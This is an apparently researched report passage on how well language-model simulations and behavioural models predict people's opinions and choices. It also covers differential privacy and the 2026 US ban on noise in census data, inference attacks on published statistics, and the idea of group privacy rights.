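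The 2024 version became known for the finding that these agents were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves were when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. The team has since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added more comparisons:

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
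| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller language model tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 85% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale (59.3 ÷ 79.5). A simulation based on demographics did hardly better, so it would be of little use for predicting what a given person thinks. The interviews clearly improved the predictions, and even a random fifth of each transcript was enough for 67.1%. But they did not help predict how people would divide or risk money in economic games, where the simulations did no better than assuming that everyone made the average choice.

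The simulated public was also more uniform and more ideologically consistent than the real one. In the simulation based on demographics, answers varied only 70% as much as real ones, and the average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.57 instead of 0.26. Adding interviews and survey answers roughly halved these gaps. A party relying on the demographic simulation would underestimate how many conservatives hold some liberal views, and these may be the voters it most wants to find.

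Park and colleagues simulated the participants in five experiments and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The richest simulation overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who trusted such a forecast would recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed. The correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.92, but with only five experiments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. This result therefore adds only weak support to the stronger evidence from the 70 experiments.

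Simulations built from a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves ranked the five effects about as well as those built from two-hour interviews, though they were much worse at predicting individuals. If this holds more widely, detailed personal data would add little to forecasts of how well a mass message works, but would matter more for choosing a message for one person. Forecasts for small groups fall between these two cases, and Park and colleagues say these forecasts need more testing.

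Simulations also predict very small effects poorly. In one experiment, the real effect was 0.04 standard deviations and could have been due to chance, but a simulation based on demographics showed a statistically significant effect of 0.23. Facebook's message raised turnout by about 0.01 standard deviations, and a simulation could easily have predicted a large effect for it, or for a message that did nothing.

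### Dutch payment apps

*Generative AI for surveys on payment apps* (Takahashi and Park, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares a simulated public with a real one. The real survey asked 2,465 people in the Netherlands in November 2022 about the benefits of payment apps and the risk that companies would misuse their data. Takahashi and Park had GPT-4o answer the same questions as 10,000 simulated Dutch residents. They assigned each resident an age group and specified whether they used a payment app, matching the survey's proportions, and had the model pick a gender. The survey's results were published after the model's training cutoff, so it could not have copied them.

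| | Real survey | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit score (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.07 |
| Average risk score (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Standard deviation of risk scores | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| "Privacy fundamentalists," who distrust companies with their data | 29% | 40% |
| "Privacy unconcerned," who mostly trust them | 9% | 0.04% |
| App users who rated benefits above the overall median | 72% | Nearly 100% |

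The simulation got the average perceived benefit nearly right. It also reproduced the main differences between groups without being instructed to. App users saw more benefit and less risk than non-users, and people worried about privacy saw less benefit and more risk. A company could have used it to guess which groups would like its app.

Anyone relying on the simulation would have greatly underestimated how many people were relaxed about the risks. If scores follow a bell curve, about 29% of real respondents rated the risk below 3, the middle of the scale, compared with about one in 2,500 simulated respondents. The simulated respondents' behavior also matched their attitudes too closely. Only 11% of simulated privacy fundamentalists used payment apps, compared with 32% of real ones.

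Takahashi and Park report an even wider gap in the spread of benefit scores, 0.82 in the simulation against 1.93 in the survey, but 1.93 is probably an error because the spreads they give for the three privacy groups imply an overall figure of about 1.27. By that figure, benefit scores still varied less in the simulation than in the survey, but the gap was smaller than it was for risk.

The obvious remedies did not work. Adding income and education left the spread of risk scores at 0.28 and raised the share of privacy fundamentalists to 61%. Raising the model's temperature setting from 0.6 to 1.4, which makes its output more random, increased the spread only from 0.27 to 0.33. Telling the model which privacy group each person belonged to raised the overall spread to 0.87, but it did so by exaggerating the differences between groups. The gap in average risk scores between fundamentalists and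 the unconcerned grew to 2.97 points, almost four times the real gap of 0.79, while simulated people within each group remained far too alike.

Takahashi and Park suspect that training meant to make ChatGPT cautious about privacy also made its simulated people cautious, but they could not test this from outside. When they changed the simulated people's country to the United States, 73% were privacy fundamentalists, although other surveys suggest that Americans are more willing than the Dutch to share data.

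A newer model than GPT-4o would not necessarily fix the problem. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o lost little variation on their American questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost 30%. The loss seems to depend on both the model and the subject, so nobody can apply a standard correction. A user needs a real survey to measure the error. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise calls simulated samples unreliable as replacements for people and studies other ways to use the predictions.

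### Be.FM and Centaur

Developers trained two other models, Be.FM and Centaur, on human choices, which should make them behave less like a cautious chatbot. In *Be.FM*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned versions of Llama 3.1, mainly on nine years of economic games played by about 68,800 people on MobLab, an online platform. They also used personality tests from 17,667 people and summaries of 2,703 economics papers.

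The team compared the distribution of the model's moves with that of human players in seven game roles. The larger version of Be.FM was closer to the human distribution than GPT-4o in all seven roles and closer than untuned Llama in six. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to share with another, its distance from the human distribution was 6.1, compared with 25.5 for GPT-4o. The test favored Be.FM, which had trained on games from the same platform, but the results suggest that tuning on real choices can restore some of the variety that ordinary chatbots lose.

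Be.FM predicted individuals much less accurately than populations. When Xie and colleagues had it predict people's personality scores from their age, gender and race, the distribution of predicted scores was close to the real one, but the correlation with each person's actual scores was only 0.13. The inputs explain much of this, because people of the same age, gender and race have very different personalities.

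Centaur covers a wider range of tasks. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. They then tuned Llama to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened earlier in the experiment. *Nature* published the work as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

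The team tested Centaur on the 10% of participants left out of training. The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%. Specialized psychological models scored 0.56, or 57%, and untuned Llama scored 0.58, or 56%. Centaur also beat a specialized model on a game with three options, one more than that model was designed for. When a familiar task was given a new story, Centaur again predicted choices better than its rivals did.

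Critics question whether these scores show that Centaur has captured how people decide. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) give the example of two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the rates swapping after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will usually be right, because people mostly stay with the better machine. But if the model plays by itself, it will never switch machines.

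When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine. Untuned Llama switched machines more clearly, even though it was worse at predicting the next choice. On another task, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored its options much as people do. People explore more when they have more rounds left, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not. The two groups used different measures, so their results may be compatible, but a simulation that passes one check and fails another needs testing on each new task.

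In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four, and did so again when given false instructions to always choose the letter J. When given only the sequence of past choices, it still beat them on two. They concluded that Centaur relies partly on patterns such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

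This evidence against Centaur is weaker than it sounds. Even without the instructions, the text still described the options and payoffs, and Centaur did significantly better with the full text. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* also points out that the critics did not address Centaur's success in new situations.

These failures matter for forecasting influence, even if an advertiser doesn't care whether Centaur thinks like a person. A new message changes the text people read, and a model that can predict well while ignoring the text may miss the effect of that change. There are also no records of how the public responded to a message it hasn't seen, so forecasting the response is more like having the model play by itself than having it predict the next choice in a long sequence.

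### Adding behavioral records

The training data for Be.FM and Centaur came from tens of thousands of people in experiments and tests, and Llama, the model underlying both, had already learned a great deal from ordinary text. Neither needed national telemetry, so keeping payment or location records private would not have prevented anyone from building them.

Xie and colleagues plan to add observational data, such as activity logs and browsing histories, to Be.FM, but the first version uses none, so its results don't show how much such data would help. Models trained on payments, like Revolut's, do use detailed records to predict what customers will do, but they weren't designed to answer questions about a new message.

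Register data added little to the language model's score in the Dutch births contest, which came mainly from a prediction made by decision trees. Adding income and education to the simulated Dutch residents did not help either, although that test assigned traits at random instead of taking them from real people's records.

In that test, Takahashi and Park assigned income and education independently, which produces too many poor graduates and too many rich people without degrees. A statistics office could avoid this by using registers to draw combinations of traits that occur in the population. A good census sample would be enough, except for very small groups.

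## The United States census: what differential privacy protects and what it leaves open

Reliable figures on very small groups usually require a full count, and the United States publishes census tables for areas as small as a city block. Federal law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person's answers. For the 2020 census, the Bureau used differential privacy to comply, which limits how much any one person's record can change the published results. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method.

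### Why the Census Bureau changed its method

From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau protected census answers by swapping some households' records before it made its tables. It changed its method because tables that look harmless individually can together reveal the records behind them.

The Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, illustrates the problem with a county that has two towns. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, imagines a brewery and a bottling company in each town, North Bend and South Bend. To hide the size of each business, the statistics office publishes only totals that cover two businesses. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned, so suppose there is a total for that pair too:

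| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both businesses in North Bend | 17 |
| Both businesses in South Bend | 28 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both bottlers | 13 |
| Both publicly owned businesses | 20 |

Adding the North Bend total to the publicly owned total counts the North Bend brewery twice and each bottler once. Subtracting the bottlers' total leaves 17 + 20 − 13 = 24, so the brewery has 12 employees. The other three numbers follow by subtraction.

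Census tables allow the same kind of calculation on a far larger scale. Each count by block, age, sex and race is an equation about the residents, and with enough equations a computer can work out a list of records that fits them all. The Bureau tried this on its 2010 tables and found, according to *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, that the 2010 protections were roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses.

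That figure comes from supporters of differential privacy and needs a baseline. Someone who guessed that every resident of an almost entirely White block was White would also be right most of the time. Reconstructed records also lack names, so an attacker needs a second list to identify the people in them. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that Bureau officials argued such lists had become easier to get, since voter registrations and commercial datasets are widely available. According to Johnson and Bowen's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, the Bureau also simulated matching records to names and concluded that the older methods were insufficient.

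The Bureau added no noise to the 2020 state totals, which determine each state's seats in Congress. It did add noise to the detailed data that states use to draw voting districts. Alabama officials sued to stop this but eventually dropped the case, and states drew their districts with the noisy data.

### The definition and the meaning of ε

A differentially private method, A, adds randomness to whatever it publishes. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results, O. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, give the condition the method must meet:

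Pr[A(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in O]

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including Alice's record cannot make any result more than about 10.5% more likely. The condition also holds with D and D′ exchanged, so the same limit applies to leaving her record out.

This factor also limits what an attacker can learn from Alice's record. Suppose the attacker knows everyone else's answers and thinks there is a 15% chance that Alice has an embarrassing trait. With an ε of 0.1, the published result can raise that chance to at most 16.3%. The coin-flipping survey described at the beginning has an ε of about 1.1, because people with the trait answer yes three times as often as people without it, and ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A yes in that survey raised the chance from 15% to 35%.

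Real systems often use much larger values of ε. Lu and Sridharan (2026), in *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy*, note that some go as high as 20, which they consider an extremely weak guarantee. The Census Bureau chose 19.61 for the 2020 redistricting data, under a relaxed version of the definition that allows a tiny chance of failure. The factor e^ε is then more than 300 million, so the formula alone rules out almost nothing.

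The noise may still have stopped many practical attacks. The formula describes the worst case, an attacker who knows everything except one person's record, and the Bureau divided its total ε of 19.61 among a very large number of statistics. But the guarantees in the examples below, which use an ε of 0.1, are much stronger than the census guarantee.

### A count of one million people

Suppose 150,000 people in a population of one million have the trait, and an agency wants to publish that count with an ε of 0.1. The standard method adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the distribution's scale is 1 ÷ ε = 10, and its standard deviation is √2 × 10, or about 14.

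The height of the curve at a distance x from the peak is proportional to e^(−x ÷ 10). Adding or removing Alice moves the peak by 1, which changes the height at any point by a factor of at most e^0.1, so this noise satisfies the definition.

About 95 times in 100, the published number would be between 149,970 and 150,030. A typical error of 14 people would change the rate from 15% to 15.0014%. The coin-flipping survey had a typical error of about 870 because it added randomness to every answer instead of once to the total. Adding it to every answer meant that respondents did not have to trust anyone with their true answers.

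Noise of the same size does far more damage in small places, as it did in Google's mobility reports:

| Population | People with the trait | Typical error in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 0.0014 points |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 0.14 points |
| 1,000 | 150 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 15 | 14 points |

The more statistics an agency publishes about the same people, the more noise it has to add to each, because the ε values add up. If Alice appears in ten counts and the total ε has to stay at 0.1, each count gets an ε of 0.01 and a typical error of 141. Specialists therefore call ε a budget. This limit also explains much of the anger among people who use census data, since the Bureau cannot give every town and researcher the table they want at full accuracy.

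### The guarantee for k people

The definition covers a change in one record, but it also implies a weaker guarantee for k people. Changing k records one after another multiplies the limit by e^ε each time, so the limit for all of them together is e^(k × ε). With an ε of 0.1, it grows like this:

| People whose records change | k × ε | How much likelier a result can become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
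| 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 10 | 22,000 times |
| 1,000 | 100 | About 10^43 times |

The guarantee still gives a family of five some protection, but it gives a group of 1,000 people none. If all 1,000 residents of a village went from not having the trait to having it, the national count would rise by 1,000, about 71 times the typical noise, and anyone who knew the count for the rest of the country would notice.

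An agency could protect the village by adding more noise. To keep k × ε at 0.1 for 1,000 people, it would need an ε of 0.0001 for each person, and the typical error in a count would be about 14,000. The national rate would still be useful, at 15% give or take 1.4 points, but a count for the village would be worthless because the error would be 14 times the village's population.

Extending the same guarantee to all one million people would require a typical error of about 14 million, so the agency might publish that 9 million people in a population of one million have the trait. No method could both give this guarantee and let readers learn how common the trait is, because a guarantee for the whole population requires the published result to be almost as likely if everyone has the trait as if nobody does.

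### Training a classifier on noisy counts

In 2010 the computer scientist Graham Cormode showed that an attacker can use the patterns that remain to predict a person's private trait, such as occupation, from traits that others can observe or look up. The attack in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* needs only counts to which the data holder has added noise, such as how many people in each occupation have a university degree.

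The attacker turns the counts into shares and combines them with a simple method called naive Bayes. For each possible occupation s, the classifier calculates

Pr[s] × Pr[t₁ | s] × Pr[t₂ | s] × … × Pr[tₘ | s]

where t₁ to tₘ are the target's known traits. Pr[s] is the share of people in that occupation, and Pr[t₁ | s] is the share of them who have the first trait. The classifier picks the occupation with the highest result. Multiplying the shares treats the traits as unrelated within each occupation, which is seldom quite true but often works well enough.

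The noise does little to stop this because each person appears in only a few of the counts. With five known traits and an ε of 0.1, the typical error in a count is about 71. If 3,000 of 4,000 professionals have a degree, an error of that size in the 3,000 changes the share from 75% to about 73% or 77%, and the prediction usually stays the same.

Cormode tested the attack on data from 30,718 adults in a survey resembling a census. Guessing the most common of 14 occupations would have been right 13% of the time, and guessing the most common of seven marital statuses 45%. The classifier beat both, and its accuracy fell only gradually as he increased the noise. Even with an ε of 0.01, it did better than guessing the most common answer.

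The classifier's predictions posed a greater privacy risk when it assigned them a probability above 80%, because accuracy among these predictions reached 85% in some tests. About a quarter of its predictions of marital status passed that threshold, but only about 1% of its predictions of occupation did. In a second dataset, a 1997 survey of internet users, the share for occupation was 17%.

The classifier was also about as accurate for people whose records he had left out of the counts, and no protection applied to those records could have helped them. Differential privacy worked as designed here, since including a person's record made almost no difference to what an attacker could learn.

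The attacker must know the target's other traits and can never be certain which predictions are right. How much this uncertainty matters depends on how the predictions are used. Cormode notes that a blackmailer can make a few false accusations before finding a real victim, but police should need stronger evidence for a search warrant. He adds that a false belief about someone can harm them as much as a true one, for example if an insurer turns them down because of it.

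Older protections can do better than differential privacy against this kind of inference. Cormode also attacked data that had been divided into small groups, with the list of occupations in each group separated from the people's other traits. In groups of seven, an attacker guessed fewer than 30% of the occupations correctly, a lower share than the classifier achieved with differential privacy. This is only weak evidence that grouping is the better protection, because grouping has other known weaknesses, and any method that hides the pattern from attackers also hides it from researchers.

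### Predicting the race of 5.8 million voters

The same issue arose over the census. In April 2021 the Bureau released trial data produced by applying its new system to the 2010 census. In a working paper on redistricting, Kenny and colleagues (2021) used the data to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, then checked the predictions against the state's voter file.

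Their method combines a voter's surname with the racial makeup of the census block where the voter lives. Suppose, to keep it simple, that a state is 25% Black and 75% White, and that half the people with a certain surname are Black. A voter with this surname lives on a block that is 80% Black. Her odds of being Black are the surname odds times the block odds, divided by the state odds:

(0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (0.25 ÷ 0.75) = 12

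Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of 92%. If noise changed the block's published share from 80% to 78%, the prediction would fall only to 91%.

Kenny and colleagues compared predictions from the 2010 data, which the Bureau had protected by swapping, with predictions from two versions that added differential privacy. Predictions from the differentially private versions appeared just as accurate across the three main racial and ethnic groups. The researchers concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection.

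Dwork and nine other specialists replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that this was the same mistake as treating the link between smoking and cancer as a breach of a smoker's privacy. The prediction depends on the voter's name and address and would change if she moved, so in their view it concerns a relationship in the population, not her in particular. They welcomed the result because the noise had preserved a pattern that researchers use.

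Neither side disputes the mathematics. Kenny and colleagues' result is good evidence that differential privacy does not stop people from inferring race, but it is not a reason for the Bureau to keep the older method, which allowed the same inference. Their test also did not measure whether an attacker could recover a particular person's census form, which the new system was meant to prevent.

The reply is less convincing about the voter than about the mathematics. A landlord who uses the prediction to turn her away harms her in particular, even if the prediction would have been different at another address. Unlike the smoker, she also gains nothing from the inference, although the block data behind it serve other public purposes, including drawing fair voting districts.

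The two sides compare the published census with different alternatives. Differential privacy compares it with a census missing only this voter's form. Her predicted race would be almost the same, so by that standard she has lost no privacy. Cormode uses a stricter standard, which the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977. Under it, publishing a statistic is a disclosure if it lets someone determine a person's value more accurately than they could without it. The alternative is then a world with no published block data, where her race would be predicted less accurately.

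No useful statistic can meet Dalenius's standard against every attacker. In an example Dwork has used, an attacker knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing the average height of Lithuanian women would then disclose hers, even if she had never taken part in a survey. This is a strong reason not to make the standard a general legal rule, but the harm can still be real when the connection is as ordinary as the one between race and neighborhood.

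Nanayakkara and Hullman add that differential privacy limits relative risk, which is how much a person's own record raises an attacker's chance of guessing correctly. People tend to care more about absolute risk. The voter may not be reassured to learn that her form barely changed a 92% prediction.

### Newer definitions and their costs

Several researchers have since tried to define privacy in ways that come closer to covering inferences or groups. In *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025), Mark Bun, Marco Carmosino and colleagues look for predictions that treat people differently because their data were used. Bun had also signed the 2021 reply to Kenny.

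To test a release for demographic coherence, one splits a dataset into two random halves and publishes a report based on one of them. Someone then trains a predictor on the report and applies it to both halves. Since chance decided who was in which half, the predictions should look much alike:

Pr[distance between the two sets of predictions ≥ α] ≤ β

α is the largest difference the data holder will accept, and β is the chance of exceeding it. The distance is roughly how far the predictions would have to shift, on average, to turn one half's distribution into the other's. The data holder can also check the distance within subgroups, because an average over everyone might hide a problem.

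Bun and colleagues give the example of a government that removes names and locations from records on disability and releases the rest. In their test on real data, a predictor trained on the released records was much more likely to correctly label people with a cognitive disability as disabled if their own records were included. An employer using the predictor could therefore harm people because they took part, even without trying to identify anyone.

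Every differentially private release also provides some demographic coherence, but some coherent releases are not differentially private, so a data holder who aims only for coherence may be able to add less noise. Coherence gives narrower protection, however, and Bun and colleagues intend it as only one of several conditions that a release should meet. It also does not limit population inference. A predictor that guesses everyone's race equally well, whether or not their records were used, passes the test perfectly, and Cormode's classifier would probably pass too.

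*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) starts with what advertisers learn about an audience. A meal-kit company might run two versions of an ad, one with a toddler and one without, and reach 100,000 people with each. If 2,000 people buy after the first and 1,000 after the second, the company learns that the audience probably includes many parents. Noise with a typical size of 14 would not hide this difference, and the company can ask a narrower question with its next pair of ads.

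The facts can be more sensitive than whether people have children, since real audience categories include heavy buyers of pregnancy tests and people who rely on credit. Hogan and colleagues use an existing definition called attribute privacy, which protects properties of a whole dataset instead of single records. They prove that any advertising system even minimally useful to advertisers must violate it. Adding noise only forces an advertiser to reach more people to learn the same thing.

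Full attribute privacy would therefore require society to give up targeted advertising and the measurement of its results. Some people would gladly accept that, but the definition also groups together practices that most people would want to distinguish. In the worst case, ads chosen only to suit the article beside them leak information too, although people widely prefer them to ads based on tracking. Hogan and colleagues therefore suggest asking which facts are sensitive in a given setting, and limiting both targeting and measurement for those facts. This requires judgments that no formula can supply, including whether an audience can be wronged as a group.

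Lu and Sridharan's measure, predictability, is designed for a data breach. They assume that an attacker has stolen part of a dataset and then sees a published result based on all of it. Predictability is the improvement in the attacker's guesses about the people whose records were not stolen:

expected error with the stolen records − expected error with the stolen records and the published result

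The data holder calculates this for the worst dataset and the most revealing of the questions it has listed as sensitive.

Suppose an attacker steals 500 of 1,000 records and finds 10 smokers among them. The data holder then publishes that about 300 of the 1,000 people smoke. The attacker can infer that about 290 of the other 500 do, or 58%. With an ε of 0.1, the noise added to the published count would typically change this estimate by less than three percentage points. Differential privacy keeps the attacker from learning more than this rate about whether any one of these 500 people smokes, but the attacker has learned a great deal about the group.

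Lu and Sridharan prove that a result can satisfy differential privacy very strongly and still have high predictability. A result can also reveal little about the average unknown person while giving one individual no differential privacy. They therefore present their measure as an addition to differential privacy.

The measure's main drawback is that the data holder has to specify which questions are sensitive and, in the basic version, how a breach would select the stolen records. A wrong guess about either could leave people unprotected. If thieves took a random half of the records, they would already know roughly how many people smoke, so the measure would allow the rate to be published because it would reveal little more. The measure also assumes that the danger comes from outsiders. Like the other definitions described here, it doesn't limit what the data holder infers from the full records.

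### The Commerce Department bans noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department issued *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, an order on how the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may protect the data they publish. The preferred method is "coarsening", which means rounding numbers, merging groups or giving ranges. The agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort. Under the order, "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies." The order also states that it does not override any law, so the agencies must still keep answers confidential.

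In August the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explained that the ban includes swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method either.

In explaining its reasons, the Bureau wrote that accurate information was now the top priority and that people had become concerned that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. A Commerce Department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence in the department's products. She did not respond when asked for examples, according to Michigan Public. Brookings' *What's the noise?* says that supporters find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand.

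The last point is reasonable, because anybody can understand a rounded number, while few people can judge whether an ε of 19.61 was a good choice. Noise also distorts figures most for small communities, which often most need good data.

But rounding to the nearest 50 also introduces a typical error of about 14, the same as the noise in the example above, and the errors can be worse when analysts combine areas. Suppose 100 blocks each have 20 Black residents. Every block's figure rounds to zero, so somebody who adds them up to draw a voting district gets zero instead of 2,000. With noise, the errors would partly cancel out, and the total would typically be within about 140 of the truth.

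Rounding can also expose a person completely. If an attacker knows that 74 other people have a trait, a published figure of 50 shows that Alice does not have it, and 100 shows that she does. An agency can prevent this by publishing fewer or broader figures, but readers then lose detail. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away a tool does not remove the trade-off between detail and privacy.

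### The critics' case

John Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy as its chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening was guaranteed to reduce detail drastically. He expected most political mapmakers to find the resulting data unusable. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), from an association of public data users, warns that a community might get figures only for its whole county or state. Even county figures could be hard to publish in places like Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents. Schools that plan using the number of children of each age might get only five- or ten-year age groups. The association notes that even some critics of the noise in the 2020 census oppose the order.

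Business statistics are also at risk. EIG's *a new threat to economic data* explains that noise makes it possible to publish detailed figures on hiring, job losses and earnings by industry, place and type of worker.

Dwork and her cosigners also argue that the order serves political interests and bypassed required procedures. They point to the Center for Renewing America, founded by Russell Vought, who now directs the White House budget office. The group had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine any individual's citizenship status, even if the census asked about it. Dwork notes that the law requires the Bureau to conceal this information.

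The complaint is good evidence of what one influential group wanted, but weaker evidence of why the Commerce Department acted. At a statistics conference in August, Bureau officials denied a political aim, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The department issued the ban with little explanation and without the usual public consultation, so it is hard for outsiders to judge. Brookings reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked what technical evidence supported the ban and whether the department consulted enough experts.

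### The effect on published data

The first visible effect was a delay to the yearly American Community Survey, the only source of local estimates for most of its more than 40 topics, including income and commuting. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it could not yet set a date for the 2025 results because it was looking for methods that complied with the order. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, urged the Commerce Secretary to resolve the problem.

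The results came out on October 29, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that data were missing.

This is reassuring only for large places. The Census Bureau (2026) explained before the release that, apart from a few supplemental tables, the yearly results cover areas with at least 65,000 people. Coarsening does little harm to the data for areas that large. The Bureau is also allowed to keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more, so some of the old protection may remain. It plans to finish moving the survey to the new rules by 2029.

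Results that combine five years of the survey cover much smaller places and will be a harder test. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing them in January 2027. Officials at the August conference had already confirmed that the Bureau would stop publishing some datasets, according to attendees' notes that Talking Points Memo obtained.

For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027 and ask for public comment. The order does not affect results already published, and researchers outside the Bureau may still use noise in their own publications. A new president could revoke the order in 2029, but by then the Bureau would have lost years of preparation for a census that uses noise.

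### Inference with and without noise

Under the ban, attackers will find it easier to reconstruct a person's own answers if the Bureau keeps publishing the same detail without noise. Publishing less may keep those answers safe, but the public would lose the statistics the Bureau withholds.

Predicting people's traits from population patterns was possible before the order, as the North Carolina test showed, and remains possible under it. Coarser tables might hinder some predictions more than noise did. In the surname example, suppose the smallest area with published data were a county that was 25% Black, like the state. The chance that the voter is Black would fall from 92% to 50%, because her address would no longer add any information.

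Mapmakers would lose the same information, but a company with its own customer records might be barely affected. For example, the Swiss researchers who inferred cardholders' age and marital status used official population figures only to check their results.

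## The proposal that groups should have privacy rights

In late 2017 the fitness company Strava published an updated map of where its users exercised. The map combined more than a billion activities, according to WGBH's *Pentagon Reviews GPS Policies After Soldiers' Strava Tracks Are Seemingly Exposed* (2018), and did not include users' names. On January 27, 2018, Nathan Ruser, an Australian conflict analyst, pointed out that the map showed where American military bases were. In North America and Europe, so many people used trackers that the lines were hard to tell apart. Fortune (2018) explained that in war zones few people except soldiers and aid workers wore them, so the bases stood out.

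Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) noted that, along with pooled data, the map showed routes only one person had taken, such as a lone soldier's patrol. It also noted that satellite images already showed most of the sites. But keeping workouts private, which Strava allowed, did little for a soldier whose colleagues' runs had already revealed the base.

An attack on the base could kill a soldier who never owned a tracker, which would harm a member through the group. The army was also harmed as a group, because it lost the secrecy of its bases and patrols, which no soldier had individually.

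The people at risk may also be civilians. In a chapter of *Group Privacy*, edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), Nathaniel Raymond imagines an aid agency that publishes a map of which refugee camps are growing fastest. Another agency writes on its blog that it looks after former child soldiers at the camp with the most new arrivals, without naming the camp. An armed group that wants the children back could identify the camp by comparing the two. Neither agency published any personal data, so rules about consent and anonymity would not have stopped either from publishing.

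### Members' privacy and the group's own privacy

Taylor and colleagues distinguish "their" privacy, which is the sum of what each member has, from "its" privacy, which belongs to the group over and above that. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, one of the editors, explains the difference with a pile of library books:

| Property | Does each book have it? | Does the pile have it? | Corresponding view of privacy rights |
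|---|---|---|---|
| Having an author | Yes | No | Only persons have them |
| Being flammable | Yes | Yes | A group has them because its members do |
| Being too heavy to lift | No | Yes | A group can have them in its own right |

A California law that took effect in 2015 lets minors delete what they have posted online. Minors as a group have this right only because each minor does. Floridi thinks the right to a private funeral, by contrast, must belong to the mourners together, since no single mourner has it. This is less clear than he suggests, because one could also say that the closest relatives hold the right and the other mourners are their guests.

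The American legal scholar Edward Bloustein introduced the term "group privacy" in the 1970s and developed it in his 1978 book *Individual and Group Privacy*. He focused on associations whose members confide in one another. People who cannot talk privately will find it hard to form friendships, plan a campaign or consult a lawyer. As Taylor and colleagues read him, the right still belongs to individuals, who each have an interest in forming and belonging to groups. Bloustein's argument covers a union committee whose meetings an employer bugs, but not the people a bank classifies as likely to default, because they have confided nothing to one another.

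### Groups that algorithms create

Such classifications are the main subject of *Group Privacy*. Floridi argues that the act of classifying people creates these groups. A retailer starts with a purpose, such as selling baby products in Oxford, then chooses the features that matter for that purpose, and those features determine who is in the group. Just 30 people can form more than a billion different groups, so it makes no sense to list all groups first and then ask which have rights. In Floridi's view, grouping people also allows them to make a claim as a group.

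Floridi adds that whoever groups people often has no interest in any particular member. "There are very few Moby-Dicks. Most of us are sardines," he writes, and a fishing net is meant for the whole shoal. Protecting an individual may therefore require protecting the group.

Mittelstadt (2017), in *From Individual to Group Privacy in Big Data Analytics*, argues that a group privacy right would protect an interest in "inviolate personality" shared by people whom an algorithm has grouped. The phrase comes from an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis that founded American privacy law. Applied to groups, it means an interest in what information others create about the group and what they do on its behalf. Floridi goes further and holds that a group's information makes up its identity, so taking it is more like kidnapping than trespassing.

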